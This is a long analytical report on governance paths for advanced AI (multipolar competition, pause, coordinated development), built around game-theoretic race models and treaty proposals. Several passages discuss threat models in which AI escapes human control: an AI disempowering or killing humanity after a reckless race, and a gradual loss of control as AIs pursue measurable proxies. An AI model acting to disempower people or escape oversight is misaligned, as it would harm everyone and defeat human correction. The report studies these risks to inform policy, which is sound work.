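# Competition, pause or coordination: comparing three paths for advanced AI

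## The three paths and what they are compared on

Several companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are openly trying to build artificial intelligence that outperforms people at most cognitive work. Most frontier development happens in the United States and China. People who study how governments should respond have proposed many plans, most of which amount to letting developers compete, pausing development for a while, or continuing together at an agreed pace. The choice affects whether people keep control of the technology, how likely it is to destroy them, how much effort rivals waste, and how well everyone lives.

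The companies' most ambitious goal is superintelligence, AI that greatly exceeds the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) defines it as superiority at all cognitive tasks, while *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) requires superiority only in virtually all "economically relevant domains", which AI might achieve sooner. The exact definition matters less than the consequences. *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* (Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn, 2018) describes cheap machines that can replace almost all human labour, including scientific research. Early versions might quickly build better ones, a feedback loop known as an intelligence explosion.

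Alignment means making an AI system pursue the goals its developers or users intend. It is hard because the system's behaviour emerges from hundreds of billions or even trillions of numbers, called the model's weights. An automated training process sets these numbers, and nobody knows how to edit a goal into them by hand afterwards. Scher and his co-authors work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit that favours a halt. They think developers are not on track to solve alignment before superintelligence arrives. Many people are less pessimistic, but few treat the problem as solved.

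One more term does a lot of work in these arguments. A decisive strategic advantage is a lead large enough to let one actor dominate all the others. The philosopher Nick Bostrom used it in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, and Grace (2014), in *Superintelligence 7*, a reading-group summary of the relevant chapter, gives the threshold as "complete world domination". Whether a project gets that far depends on the gap between it and the runner-up, and the faster AI improves, the more a lead of a few months is worth. The AI researcher Paul Christiano, in a guest contribution to Grace's post, was doubtful. New technologies usually spread before a small group can rule with them, and he reckoned that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need something like a 10,000-fold jump in productivity to outcompete the rest of the world. (The multiple shrinks as the budget grows. By the same arithmetic,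 a team with a hundred billion dollars needs roughly a hundredfold jump, which is still enormous but a good deal easier to imagine.)

### Who decides, what is allowed, who can check

Three questions separate the paths reasonably well.

| Path | Who decides the pace? | What may developers do? | Who can check? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multipolar competition | Each company or state, for itself | Whatever their own laws and policies permit | Their own regulators, if anyone |
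| Pause | Whoever has agreed to stop | Use existing AI, but build nothing more capable | The other parties, if there are any |
| Coordinated development | The main developers or states, jointly | Build more capable AI under shared rules and limits | The other parties |

Multipolar competition includes rivalry between governments as well as between companies. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) describes four scenarios for the coming years, three of which are forms of multipolar competition. In "Light-Touch", private firms race with little government interference. In "US National Project", the American government itself races, hoping to gain control of AI development worldwide. In "Threat of Sabotage", progress is slow because each country holds back for fear that rivals will wreck its projects. In all three, the rivals have no agreement about pace, and they learn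 about each other's work mostly from spying or from what the others choose to publish.

For a pause, the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues answers all three questions. An executive council, at first just the United States and China, governs the halt. People may keep using today's AI, but developers may not train a new model with more than $10^{24}$ floating-point operations (arithmetic steps), slightly less than many near-frontier models of 2025 needed. Training runs between $10^{22}$ and $10^{24}$ need approval and monitoring. The treaty also restricts research into better algorithms, since those would let developers train equally capable models with fewer operations. Both sides check compliance by tracking AI chips and inspecting the places that house them. The halt ends when certain conditions are met, not on a set date. A statement signed by tens of thousands of people in late 2025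 would rule out building superintelligence until most scientists agree that developers can build it safely and keep it under control, and the public firmly supports it. Scher and colleagues think reaching that point could take decades.

Under coordinated development, frontier AI continues to advance. *AI 2040*, a scenario published in July 2026 by the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting nonprofit, recommends that the American and Chinese governments act together to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. In the scenario, companies keep training models while the two governments raise a ceiling on capability together and audit each other's data centres. A single international project that did all frontier work would also count as coordinated development.

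### Where the categories overlap

That same plan contains a pause. In *Introducing Plan A* (2026), the two countries stop in the mid-2030s, when AIs are about as capable as the top human geniuses, and use those systems to work on alignment before going further. Journalists labelled the plan differently, and each label fairly describes part of it. Axios' *First look* (2026) quoted the plan's call for a "verified slowdown" in which many companies in many countries keep scaling up, while Semafor described a "temporary pause".

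A pause doesn't last without coordination. Scher and colleagues estimated in late 2025 that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. An American–Chinese halt that nobody enforced on the rest of the world might hold for a couple of years before another country caught up. These are rough guesses, and leads change, but if they are roughly right, any pause much longer than that would require an international agreement with inspectors. Barnett and Scher use the term "Off Switch" for the technical, legal and institutional means to halt AI development on demand. Coordinated development needs nearly all of the same means, because a shared limit is worth little if nobody can tell who has exceeded it.

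The practical difference between a joint pause and coordinated development is that a pause keeps the agreed limit on capability fixed until stated conditions are met, while coordinated development raises it by agreement. A stop of a year or two along the way can still be part of coordinated development. Pacing means slowing the growth of capabilities, without stopping it, so that safety work can keep up. It is usually part of coordinated development, but a company that slows down by itself while its rivals carry on is also pacing, even though it is still in a competition.

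Other papers divide the options differently, which makes their conclusions harder to apply here. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) offers the United States two options, a national project to get superintelligence first or a multilateral control regime that includes China, so a joint pause and coordinated development both fall under the second option. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) separates those two and suggests that channelling AI's development may be more feasible than restricting its capabilities. The game theory in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* concerns a mutual moratorium, which a state might welcome even if it fears stopping alone, so an argument against "a pause" may apply only to a unilateral one.

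### Paths and end states

A path is how the world develops advanced AI, and an end state is who holds power afterwards. People often use "multipolar" for both.

The standard vocabulary for end states comes from Bostrom (2005). *What is a Singleton?* defines a singleton as a world order with one decision-making agency at the top, able to fend off any threat to its own supremacy and to exert effective control over major features of its domain, including taxation and territory. A singleton could be a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship, a superintelligent machine that nobody can thwart, or even a moral code that everybody follows and that enforces itself. It need not be uniform or intrusive. Like a liberal state, it might contain a huge variety of people and institutions pursuing their own ends, and intervene only to keep the peace. All versions share the capacity to solve global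 coordination problems, including arms races.

The alternative is a multipolar outcome, in which society has to live with several competing superintelligent systems, none of them in overall charge. Bostrom discusses this in a chapter of *Superintelligence*, and a more recent essay, *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* (2026), makes the same division under different names. A multipolar outcome may not be final. Bostrom also considered the possibility that a singleton emerges from it later.

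The path taken does not by itself determine which of these outcomes follows. A race can end in one dominant power, which is what some racers want. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes states that treat the contest as winner-take-all because coming second would mean "utter strategic subordination". A winner with a decisive strategic advantage could stop everyone else from catching up, ending the competition. *Outcomes of the Geopolitical Singularity*, an online essay that sorts the possibilities into unipolar, multipolar and catastrophic, describes other ways the paths could end. In one scenario, a country races in secret, wins outright, and then gives its power away so that all humans have a roughly equal say. In another, the nuclear powers pool frontier development in one inspected complex and build a superintelligence that serves all their governments, so many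 powers remain. In a third, a country races so hard for dominance that it cuts corners, and its own AI disempowers or kills everyone.

Many states can coexist with a single highest authority, which the usual two-way division hides. In one world that the same essay counts as multipolar, rival states sign a treaty and superintelligent AIs enforce it, so that no state can ever take over a large share of the others. That arrangement looks a lot like a singleton by Bostrom's definition, since there is one set of rules at the top and nobody can break it. So asking whether there should be many powers or one is a poor substitute for asking whether developers should compete or coordinate, and evidence on one question doesn't settle the other. For example, a forecast of wages in a world of competing AIs concerns an end state, while a model of developers skimping on safety concerns a path.

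### The four criteria

Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn listed many things a good policy on superintelligence should achieve, trying to stay neutral between ideologies. Much of the list fits under four criteria.

*Existential risk* is the probability of catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. A permanent worldwide tyranny would count. Bostrom and colleagues suggest judging a path partly by how much quality-adjusted effort goes into safety along the way. This effort is easier to observe than the probability of catastrophe, but a path with a lot of safety research could still end in catastrophe.

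*Wasted resources* are losses that a different arrangement would have avoided without making anyone worse off. Economists call an outcome with such losses Pareto inferior. Arms races are the obvious example, and Bostrom notes that they are costly even when no war follows. Unused opportunities also count as waste.

*Welfare* is how well lives go, and it depends a great deal on timing. Bostrom and colleagues say superintelligence might fairly soon lead to medicine that removes ageing as a limit on lifespan. Anyone who cares a lot about their own or their family's survival therefore has a reason to want superintelligence in time to benefit. Bostrom and colleagues also count the welfare of artificial minds, if such minds turn out to have interests, and worry that jurisdictions protecting digital workers would lose business to those that don't.

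*Human control* should be split into two parts. The first is control over AI systems, which is people's ability to direct, correct or switch off the AIs they have built, and the institutions that rely on them. The second is control over the pace of development, which is people's collective ability to slow or stop the building of more capable AI. Many comparisons don't separate the two, but Barnett and Scher do. They use "Loss of Control" to mean AI disempowering humanity, and treat the Off Switch as the remedy for a runaway pace.

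It is easy to have one without the other. Suppose every company's AI obeyed its owner perfectly. Control over systems would be excellent, and yet no company or government could safely slow down, because its rivals wouldn't. *Introducing Plan A* has the American government discover exactly this in the late 2020s: it has no grip on the situation for as long as the race goes on. A worldwide halt does the reverse. It gives people command of the pace without making any AI easier to steer. So someone who praises competition because no single AI can take over, and someone who condemns it because nobody can stop, may both be right. (AI safety researchers also use "control" in a narrower technical sense, for keeping an AI that might be misaligned in conditions where it can't do much harm. That belongs with control over systems.)

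The criteria overlap. An AI takeover, for example, is both a loss of control and a catastrophe, so a comparison that scores it under both criteria counts it twice.

### The ranking, and where a pause fits

A familiar ordering of these futures puts catastrophe at the bottom, a fragmented and competitive world in the middle, and coordinated progress at the top. This mixes an outcome, catastrophe, with two things that might be paths or end states. It also combines two claims of very different strength: that catastrophe is worse than a competitive world, and that a competitive world is worse than coordinated progress.

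Set the value of catastrophe at zero. If $p$ is the chance that a path ends in catastrophe, and $S$ is the average value of the outcomes where it doesn't, the path is worth $(1-p)S$. Competition then beats catastrophe whenever $p$ is below one and surviving is worth anything at all. That is close to true by definition, and a race with a 90% chance of killing everyone would pass. The claim with content is the other one, that

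$$(1-p_{\text{comp}})\,S_{\text{comp}} < (1-p_{\text{coord}})\,S_{\text{coord}}$$

and lower risk alone doesn't guarantee it. Take some invented numbers. Competition carries a 20% risk and is worth 100 if it goes well, which makes 80. Coordination halves the risk to 10%, but the agreement hardens into a mediocre global regime worth 85, which makes 76.5. Coordination loses. To rescue the ranking one has to show that coordination lowers the risk by enough, or that what it leaves behind is at least nearly as good, and preferably both.

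A pause doesn't have a natural slot in this ordering, because it is a temporary condition. Barnett and Scher, who favour a halt over everything else they consider, list "Not a complete strategy" among its drawbacks, and they want it so that a more mature field can later build the technology cautiously and in coordination. *Outcomes of the Geopolitical Singularity* likewise treats a global moratorium as an intermediate state, one its author doesn't expect to delay superintelligence by more than a few decades. If $q$ is the chance that coordinated development follows the pause, and the race resumes otherwise, then

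$$V_{\text{pause}} = I + q\,V_{\text{coord}} + (1-q)\,V_{\text{race}}$$

where $I$ is the net value of the waiting period itself. It includes the benefits people go without, and the background hazard, which is the yearly chance of death or catastrophe from causes other than the AI transition. The two values on the right are those the paths would have after the pause, and they may differ from today's: years of safety research could make even a resumed race less dangerous, while cheaper chips and better algorithms could make it harder to police. The same two-year halt might be excellent or pointless depending on $q$. Only a pause that never ended would escape this dependence, and it would be an end state in its own right, a world that gives up whatever superintelligence could have offered.

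## Why rivals cut safety, and when they would stop

When a developer in a race tests a model thoroughly, or holds back one that behaves oddly, it loses weeks that a rival can use to get ahead. If it skips the testing and the model turns out to be catastrophic, the rival suffers too. Game theorists have tried to work out how much safety competitors would give up under this pressure, and what would make them stop racing.

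### The leader's margin

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) introduced the model that most later work starts from. In its model, several teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability $c$ and chooses a safety level $s$ between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is $c - s$, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability $s$ and causes a disaster for everybody with probability $1-s$.

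A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's safe success at $1-e$, where $e$ is enmity. A team with $e=0$ doesn't care who wins, while one with $e=1$ considers a rival's safe success as bad as a disaster.

Now suppose that two teams know each other's strength, and that one leads by $\Delta$. The leader wants to be as safe as it can be without losing. If it chooses safety $s$, the runner-up can overtake only by cutting its own safety to just under $s-\Delta$, and $s-\Delta$ is then roughly its expected payoff. By staying behind, it gets $(1-e)s$ instead. Overtaking isn't worth it as long as

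$$(1-e)\,s \ge s-\Delta, \qquad\text{that is,}\qquad s \le \frac{\Delta}{e}.$$

So the leader picks a safety level of $\Delta/e$, or 1 if $\Delta/e$ is more than 1. This is a Nash equilibrium, meaning neither team can do better by changing only its own choice.

With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.8, the leader's safety is 0.25, so the race ends in disaster three times out of four. The runner-up could still win by dropping its safety to 0.05, but its expected payoff would be 0.05, the same as from letting the leader win ($0.2 \times 0.25 = 0.05$). If enmity falls to 0.4, safety doubles to 0.5 because the teams mind each other's success less, even though they are no better at building AI and no more afraid of disaster.

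Those percentages are not forecasts, because the safety scale has no real-world units. In the model, $e$ also cannot exceed 1 and the value of disaster cannot fall below 0, so a team can't regard extinction as worse than the worst possible defeat. Several later models drop that restriction, with large effects.

### More rivals, more information, more luck

To find the average outcome, Armstrong and colleagues draw each team's capability at random from between 0 and a maximum $\mu$. The smaller $\mu$ is, the less capability decides the race and the more a team gains by taking risks. With $\mu = 2$ and full enmity, their formulas give the following chances of disaster.

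| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even its own | 0% | 60% |
| Its own capability only | 33% | 67% |
| Everybody's capability | 42% | 67% |

Adding teams usually increases the danger. The one exception is when teams know only their own capability and skill matters a lot. Then only weak teams cut safety, and the more teams there are, the less likely it is that a weak one wins.

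Less obviously, teams are safest when they have no idea where they stand in the race, because they can't tell whether cutting corners would be worth the risk. A team can judge this exactly when it sees a rival right behind it.

That result depends partly on the assumption that the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, added luck. If $k$ is a state's capability minus its safety, state $i$ beats state $j$ with probability

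$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-m(k_i-k_j)}}$$

Here $e$ is the mathematical constant, not enmity. The number $m$ measures how decisive a performance lead is. At $m=0$ the outcome is a coin toss, and as $m$ grows the model approaches the Armstrong model. At $m=6$, a lead of 0.1 gives a 65% chance of winning.

More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because a small cut in safety gives a larger increase in the chance of victory. But openness, where states know each other's capabilities and not only their own, is harmful only in very decisive races. In the example that Emery-Xu and colleagues plot, openness lowers risk when decisiveness, $m$, is below 6 and raises it above 6. When luck matters a lot, even close rivals gain little by cutting safety, and openness mainly shows states with very different capabilities that they have no reason to race.

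One of their historical cases shows how ignorance of a rival's progress can lead a country to race against a lead that doesn't exist. In 1957 the US Air Force privately believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in intercontinental missiles. By the time Washington learned otherwise, in 1961, the US had built 40 and the Soviet Union had 4. The case is weak evidence about skipping safety tests, because it was a build-up of a known weapon.

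Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that states will see a race as decisive when they expect fast progress and feel sure of the technical path. They point to nuclear physicists, who still published key results on fission openly when nobody knew how much uranium a bomb would need, but became secretive as success began to look likely. AI companies that expect predictable gains from more computing power are probably closer to the later stage.

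A long lead isn't always reassuring either. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) asked when states would deploy a technology before learning how to make it safe. Between moderately hostile rivals, the one behind holds off deploying unless it catches up. Between bitter enemies, a wider gap raises the risk, according to Emery-Xu and colleagues' summary of an earlier version of the paper. So the reassuring part of the Armstrong result, that a leader far ahead can be careful, holds only if the rival behind accepts its position.

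### The moratorium game

Those models address how careful a racer will be, while *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* examines when a state would rather not race at all. Two states each choose to race or to "pause". A racing state has safety $s = 0.85$, meaning a 15% chance of catastrophe if it wins, and a pausing state has safety $s = 1$. The 15% is a rough figure based on surveys of AI researchers.

Four more quantities describe the situation:

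- $\Delta$ is the frontrunner's lead in capability.
- $\sigma$ is technological uncertainty. It plays the part of luck, so a high $\sigma$ means a less decisive race.
- $W$ is the winner's advantage, from 0 to 1. A safe win is worth 1 and a safe loss $1-W$.
- $C$ is the cost of losing control of superintelligence. Catastrophe is worth $-C$ to both states, and $C$ may be greater than 1.

If both states make the same choice, the frontrunner wins with probability $P = 1/(1+e^{-\Delta/\sigma})$. A state that races while the other pauses gets a boost, $B = (1-s)/\sigma$, which raises its chance of winning from $P$ to $P/(P+(1-P)e^{-B})$. State $i$'s expected payoff is then

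$$\Pr(i\text{ wins})\,[s_i-(1-s_i)C] \;+\; \Pr(i\text{ loses})\,[s_j(1-W)-(1-s_j)C].$$

If two equally strong states with $W=1$ and $\sigma = 0.2$ both pause, each has an even chance of a safe win, so pausing is worth 0.5. If one races instead, its chance of winning rises from 50% to 68%, but a win now brings a 15% risk of catastrophe, so racing is worth $0.68 \times (0.85 - 0.15C)$. This falls to 0.5 when $C$ reaches about 0.76, and above that neither state gains by breaking a mutual pause.

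Pausing while the other side races is harder to justify, because it means a lower chance of winning and leaves most of the danger in place. It pays only once $C$ passes about 2.2. In general, a state should pause alongside a pausing rival if

$$C \ge \frac{W}{1-s}\,(1-e^{-B})(1-P) - 1,$$

and should pause even against a racing rival if

$$C \ge \frac{sW}{1-s}\,(e^{B}-1)(1-P) - 1,$$

where $P$ is that state's own chance of winning when both do the same thing. For evenly matched states this gives:

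| Winner's advantage $W$ | Uncertainty $\sigma$ | Mutual pause is stable from $C$ = | Pausing alone pays from $C$ = |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.76 | 2.16 |
| 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.23 | 1.22 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 1.59 | 8.86 |

These thresholds separate the paper's "worlds". In Preemption, below the lower threshold, both states race whatever they think of the outcome. In Trust, between the two thresholds, mutual pausing and mutual racing are both stable, and each state does what it expects the other to do. In Safe Harmony, above the higher threshold, both states pause without needing any assurance.

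The remaining world, Subversion, requires unequal rivals. If one state has a lead of 0.2, with $W=1$ and $\sigma=0.2$ unchanged, it pauses once $C$ passes about 0.70, even if the laggard races. The laggard has more to gain from a sprint, so it keeps racing until $C$ is about 1.57. Between those values, the leader pauses and the laggard tries to overtake it. A clear lead therefore removes the need for trust but makes a mutual pause harder to reach, since the laggard has to fear catastrophe about twice as much as it would at parity.

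The threshold still looks low. With $W=1$, a total but safe defeat is worth 0, so $C=0.76$ means that catastrophe is worse than such a defeat by about three quarters of the gap between defeat and victory. A government would exceed this threshold if it thought human extinction was only twice as far below victory as subordination to a rival.

However, two states that "pause" in this game still develop superintelligence, and one of them still wins; they just do it more slowly and with no risk. In this report's terms, that is coordinated development, or pacing, with perfect safety, which nobody currently knows how to achieve at any speed. The game also leaves out the downsides of waiting. Both assumptions make restraint look better than it is. The game does show that two self-interested states might both choose a slow, safe route if one existed.

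*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* also argues that states are coming to see a higher $C$, citing open letters, opinion polls, the 2023 Bletchley summit and the safety institutes governments set up afterwards. This is weak support. Most of the polls asked whether people worry about AI, which has more to do with how likely a catastrophe is than with how bad it would be compared with losing to China. Some official evidence also points the other way, such as the American government's AI Action Plan of July 2025, which has "Winning the Race" in its title.

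### Prisoner's dilemma or trust dilemma

Much of the argument over whether rivals could stop concerns two models from game theory. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever the other does, so both race, although both would prefer that neither did. In a trust dilemma (also called a coordination game or a stag hunt), each side wants to hold back if the other will, and to race if the other races. An agreement needs penalties to last in a prisoner's dilemma, but in a trust dilemma it needs only good evidence that the other side is complying.

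*The Manhattan Trap* makes the best-known case for the trust dilemma. It argues that a state would race to build superintelligence only if it expected a decisive military advantage. But the prospect of that advantage would give its rival reason to attack before the project finished. A system that powerful could also defeat its makers' own army if they lost control of it, and if they kept control, the few people in charge of it could overthrow their own government. Anyone who accepts this reason for racing should therefore expect even the winner to do badly.

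The paper assigns a value of 10 to each side if both hold back and 1 to each if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. With those numbers, a state should hold back if it thinks there is more than about an 11% chance that its rival will too. The numbers are only illustrative, and the conclusion depends on them. Another example in the paper leads to the opposite conclusion. A government believes that building superintelligence carries a 10% risk of losing control, and that if it abstains, there is a 20% chance that China will build it, which it considers equally bad. If the government cares only about national survival, it will build superintelligence.

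Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, written at the RAND Corporation, an American policy research organisation, take no side on which game is being played. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can substitute for people at most or all tasks of economic or military importance. The country that gets there first receives $A$ and the other $B$. If either accelerates at the expense of safety, both pay an expected cost $c$. A country that stays careful while its rival accelerates has a chance $x$, less than one half, of being first. The game is a prisoner's dilemma when

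$$(0.5-x)(A-B) > c$$

and a trust dilemma when the inequality points the other way. If being first is worth 100, being second is worth 20, and the careful country still has a 30% chance, the left-hand side is $0.2 \times 80 = 16$. The countries can settle on restraint if they think acceleration costs each of them more than 16.

In this model a country never gains by holding back alone, because one accelerating country already imposes the whole cost $c$ and a second adds nothing to the danger. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption might be wrong. If two reckless projects each carried an independent 15% risk, for example, the combined risk would be about 28%, so a country could reduce its own danger by staying careful even while its rival raced. The moratorium game allows for something similar because the winner's own safety level sets the risk, which is why it has a Safe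 Harmony world and the RAND model doesn't.

The race can also run over many rounds, in any of which AGI might arrive. The countries then earn something along the way, and those earnings matter more the further off AGI seems. If careful development earns more in the meantime, a more distant AGI makes cooperation easier. If acceleration earns more, as it may for companies selling access to their newest models, a more distant AGI makes cooperation harder, because each round of restraint gives up earnings now to avoid a catastrophe that is far away.

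A forum post, *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* (2026), models a halt in which nobody builds superintelligence, nothing changes, and everyone's payoff is zero. A lone builder either wins or dooms everyone. If doom is $k$ times as bad as winning is good, building alone has a negative expected payoff once the chance of doom exceeds $1/(k+1)$. That threshold is 10% when $k=9$ and 1% when $k=99$. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, and Elon Musk have both publicly put the risk at 10% or more, so by their own estimates a stable agreement may be possible in principle.

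How bad it would be to lose the race doesn't affect this threshold, but it does affect how much trust an agreement needs. Suppose that $k=9$, that losing is as bad as winning is good, and that the chance of doom is 12%, just over the threshold. By the post's own payoffs, each side should then hold back only if it is at least 81% sure that the other will. If losing is five times as bad as winning is good, the figure rises to 93%. If losing is only as bad as winning is good but the chance of doom is 30%, 26% is enough. Calling the AI race a trust dilemma therefore isn't very informative, because one that requires 93% confidence between hostile governments will probably end in a race, just as a prisoner's dilemma would.

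In a preliminary paper, *The Tragedy of Productivity*, Dasdan (2026) reaches the gloomier conclusion that AI governance is a prisoner's dilemma. This holds only if racing leaves each actor better off than restraint whatever the others do, which is the point in dispute. The paper is more useful on how the number of actors matters. If each actor's gain from defecting stays the same and the harm spreads evenly over everyone, adding actors reduces the share of the harm that falls on the one who caused it. Two governments might therefore be in a trust dilemma while a dozen companies are in a prisoner's dilemma. The number of actors matters less for an existential catastrophe, because the harm of extinction to each actor doesn't shrink as more actors share it.

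### Whether winning brings dominance

All these games need a value for victory, and people who favour racing tend to set it very high. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, argue that even the likely winner shouldn't race. Their payoff tables show why the danger of a mutual race isn't enough to make that case. They start from a prisoner's dilemma in which a lone racer gets 4, mutual restraint gives each side 3, mutual racing gives each side 2, and a side that holds back alone gets 0. They then lower the 2 to 1 to account for the risks of racing. The result is still a prisoner's dilemma, because a state does better by racing whether its rival holds back (4 rather than 3) or races (1 rather than 0). To change the game, one has to show that racing alone is also a bad choice.

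Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think it more plausible that a decisive strategic advantage would require a lead of many levels of AI, perhaps level 30 against a competitor's 15, than that some level would give its owner this advantage even over a rival one level below, as advocates of racing imagine. Military power also depends on large numbers of weapons, which factories and robots have to make. A lead of many levels would be hard to build. Catching up is often cheaper than pushing the frontier, partly because a follower can train its model on the outputs of the leader's. It could also steal the leader's model. Most people put AI companies' security at level 2 or 3 on a five-level scale, where the top level can withstand a determined attack by a leading state. A rival about to lose might also resort to sabotage.

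The main reply is that an intelligence explosion could turn a lead of a few months into a gap of many levels before anyone caught up or stole anything. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum treat this as an open question, and the disagreement probably depends on it. If better AI speeds up progress only weakly, winning is worth less. In the moratorium game, a fall in $W$ from 1 to 0.7 cuts the threshold for a stable mutual pause from 0.76 to 0.23. If the feedback is strong, winning is worth as much as the racers say, but developers have much less time to notice that a system is going wrong. It is inconsistent for a government to count on an explosion to win but ignore it when estimating the danger.

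### Stopping when the rival can see it

Most of these games leave out the fact that real developers can watch one another and react. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms whose technology advances until they choose to stop for good. Each firm's profit rises with its own technology and falls with its rival's. Every advance of the frontier carries some risk of a disaster that permanently ends both firms' profits. A firm that stops keeps earning from the technology it has already built, so stopping is a pause in development.

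If each firm sees at once when the other stops, there is a point beyond which neither will go. Let $\pi(t,t)$ be a firm's profit when both have reached technology level $t$, and $\lambda(t)$ the rate at which disaster threatens there. That limit is the first level at which

$$\frac{\partial \log \pi}{\partial t_i}(t,t) \le \lambda(t),$$

that is, where a little more progress by one firm, with the other standing still, would raise its profits by a smaller proportion than the risk it adds. If another month of development would lift profits by 3% for good and carries a 2% chance of ruin, the firm carries on. If the figures are the other way round, it stops, knowing that its rival will see this and stop too. A monopolist would stop earlier or at the same point, because it has no competitor whose progress makes its own more profitable.

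So competition doesn't have to end in disaster, even between selfish firms with no treaty. But the firms may not stop cutting safety until the risk is far higher than the public would accept. If two firms together ran a 2% risk of disaster every month for two years before stopping, the chance of disaster in that time would be 38%.

The result also depends on each firm being able to see the other stop. If detection is slow, racing forever can become self-enforcing, because a firm that stops loses ground for too long before its rival responds. With good but imperfect monitoring, both firms eventually stop, though each would prefer the other to stop first. They still overshoot, but by less when detection is faster.

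Whether firms stop also depends on trust, which Fudenberg and Koh define as each firm's belief that the other isn't a fanatic who will never stop. They study trust when each firm would stop at once if its rival did. With little trust, every equilibrium is a race to ruin. With high trust, two firms that aren't fanatics are very unlikely to race forever. In between, both immediate stopping and a race to ruin are possible, and faster detection can at first make things worse, because a firm that will soon learn whether its rival has stopped may prefer to find out before stopping itself.

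This is compatible with Armstrong and colleagues' finding that information was harmful in their model, because the two models concern different information. Knowing how strong a rival is can encourage a developer to speed up, while knowing that the rival has stopped makes it safe to stop as well. A good inspection system would therefore confirm that a data centre isn't training a forbidden model and reveal as little as possible about what else its owner can do. *The Manhattan Trap* calls for the same kind of inspection, though its reason is that states refuse inspections that expose their military secrets.

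### What competition does to safety work

Racing arguably leaves less time for safety, whatever developers intend. If a race doubles the speed of AI progress, safety researchers have half as long to study each generation of models before a more capable one replaces it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that much safety work is only useful to developers who can stop. Tests for dangerous abilities, audits for hidden goals and forecasts of risk all help a company judge when to hold back, but they are of little use if competition keeps it from doing so.

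Supporters of racing reply that alignment research needs advanced models, both to study and to use as research assistants. OpenAI once planned to build an automated alignment researcher. Alignment research may well need such models, but that is a reason to reach each level of capability, not to hurry past it. A slower developer gets the same models and has longer to work with them. Governments also don't write laws and treaties faster when the technology advances faster.

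Direct evidence about how companies behave is much thinner than the theory. OpenAI promised its long-term safety team 20% of the computing power it had secured by 2023. *Fortune* reported in 2024, after the team had been disbanded, that the company never honoured the promise. Abraham and colleagues note that Sergey Brin, one of Google's founders, urged its AI staff in 2025 to work 60-hour weeks to win the race to AGI. Both cases fit the models but are weak evidence for them. A company might deny a safety team computing power because of internal politics or a chip shortage, and longer hours could in principle go into safety too. A better test would be whether companies shorten their safety testing when a rival draws level and lengthen it when they pull ahead, as the Armstrong model predicts. Companies may also have a competitive reason to be careful, since Abraham and colleagues mention that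 accidents from hasty development could provoke a public backlash and cost a leader its advantage.

Company leaders' statements suggest a trust dilemma. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. "I think so," he said. Amodei agreed that it would be better for the world, but thought it very hard to get "an enforceable agreement where they slow down and we slow down". *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) cites an essay Amodei published in September, "We must pace the frontier". If they mean what they say, both men prefer joint restraint to racing ahead alone. But someone in a prisoner's dilemma also has reason to say this, since he gains if the others believe him and stop.

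*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) studied how people behave in a simulated race by matching 338 participants in pairs. In each round, a player chose either safe development, which moved them one step forward, or unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more immediately. Unsafe choices increased the risk that a player who won or tied would suffer a setback, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group. After five rounds, the race had a one-in-five chance of ending each round.

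People often chose the unsafe option, even when the maximum risk was 90%. The experimenters had predicted that players would be more careful at 90% than at 60%, and that players' general attitude to risk would explain their choices. The data supported neither prediction. Unsafe play was instead associated with the state of the race. The odds that a player would choose the unsafe option were nearly twice as high if the opponent had just done so, and players who had fallen behind tended to take more risks than those in front.

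Fernández Domingos and Han found these patterns only after their planned tests had failed, and the effect of being ahead was statistically significant in one version of their full analysis but not in another. The players were also risking their own winnings, not everybody's lives. Still, their responses to one another look more like those in a trust dilemma than in a prisoner's dilemma, where an opponent's last move shouldn't matter unless it helps predict the next one. The players also seem to resemble the laggard in the Subversion world, who keeps sprinting after the leader has slowed down.

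## How people can lose control when no single AI takes over

In the race models, disaster comes from a single AI that the winner built with too little care. People could also lose control without such an accident. In a competitive world, they might hand over one decision after another to AIs that do roughly what their owners ask, each time for a sensible reason, until the decisions left to people hardly affect what happens. They would then have lost control of companies, markets and governments, even if they could still switch off any particular machine.

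### Getting what you measure

In an influential forum post, *What failure looks like* (2019), Paul Christiano points out that trial and error works only for goals that someone can measure fairly quickly. A campaign can test which message wins the most votes, but a voter has no quick way to test whether the candidate would help create the kind of society she wants. Similarly, reported crimes are easier to measure than actual crimes, and wealth on paper is easier to measure than real control over resources. Machine learning is trial and error on an enormous scale, so Christiano expects it to make society much better at reaching measurable goals than at reaching the ones people actually care about.

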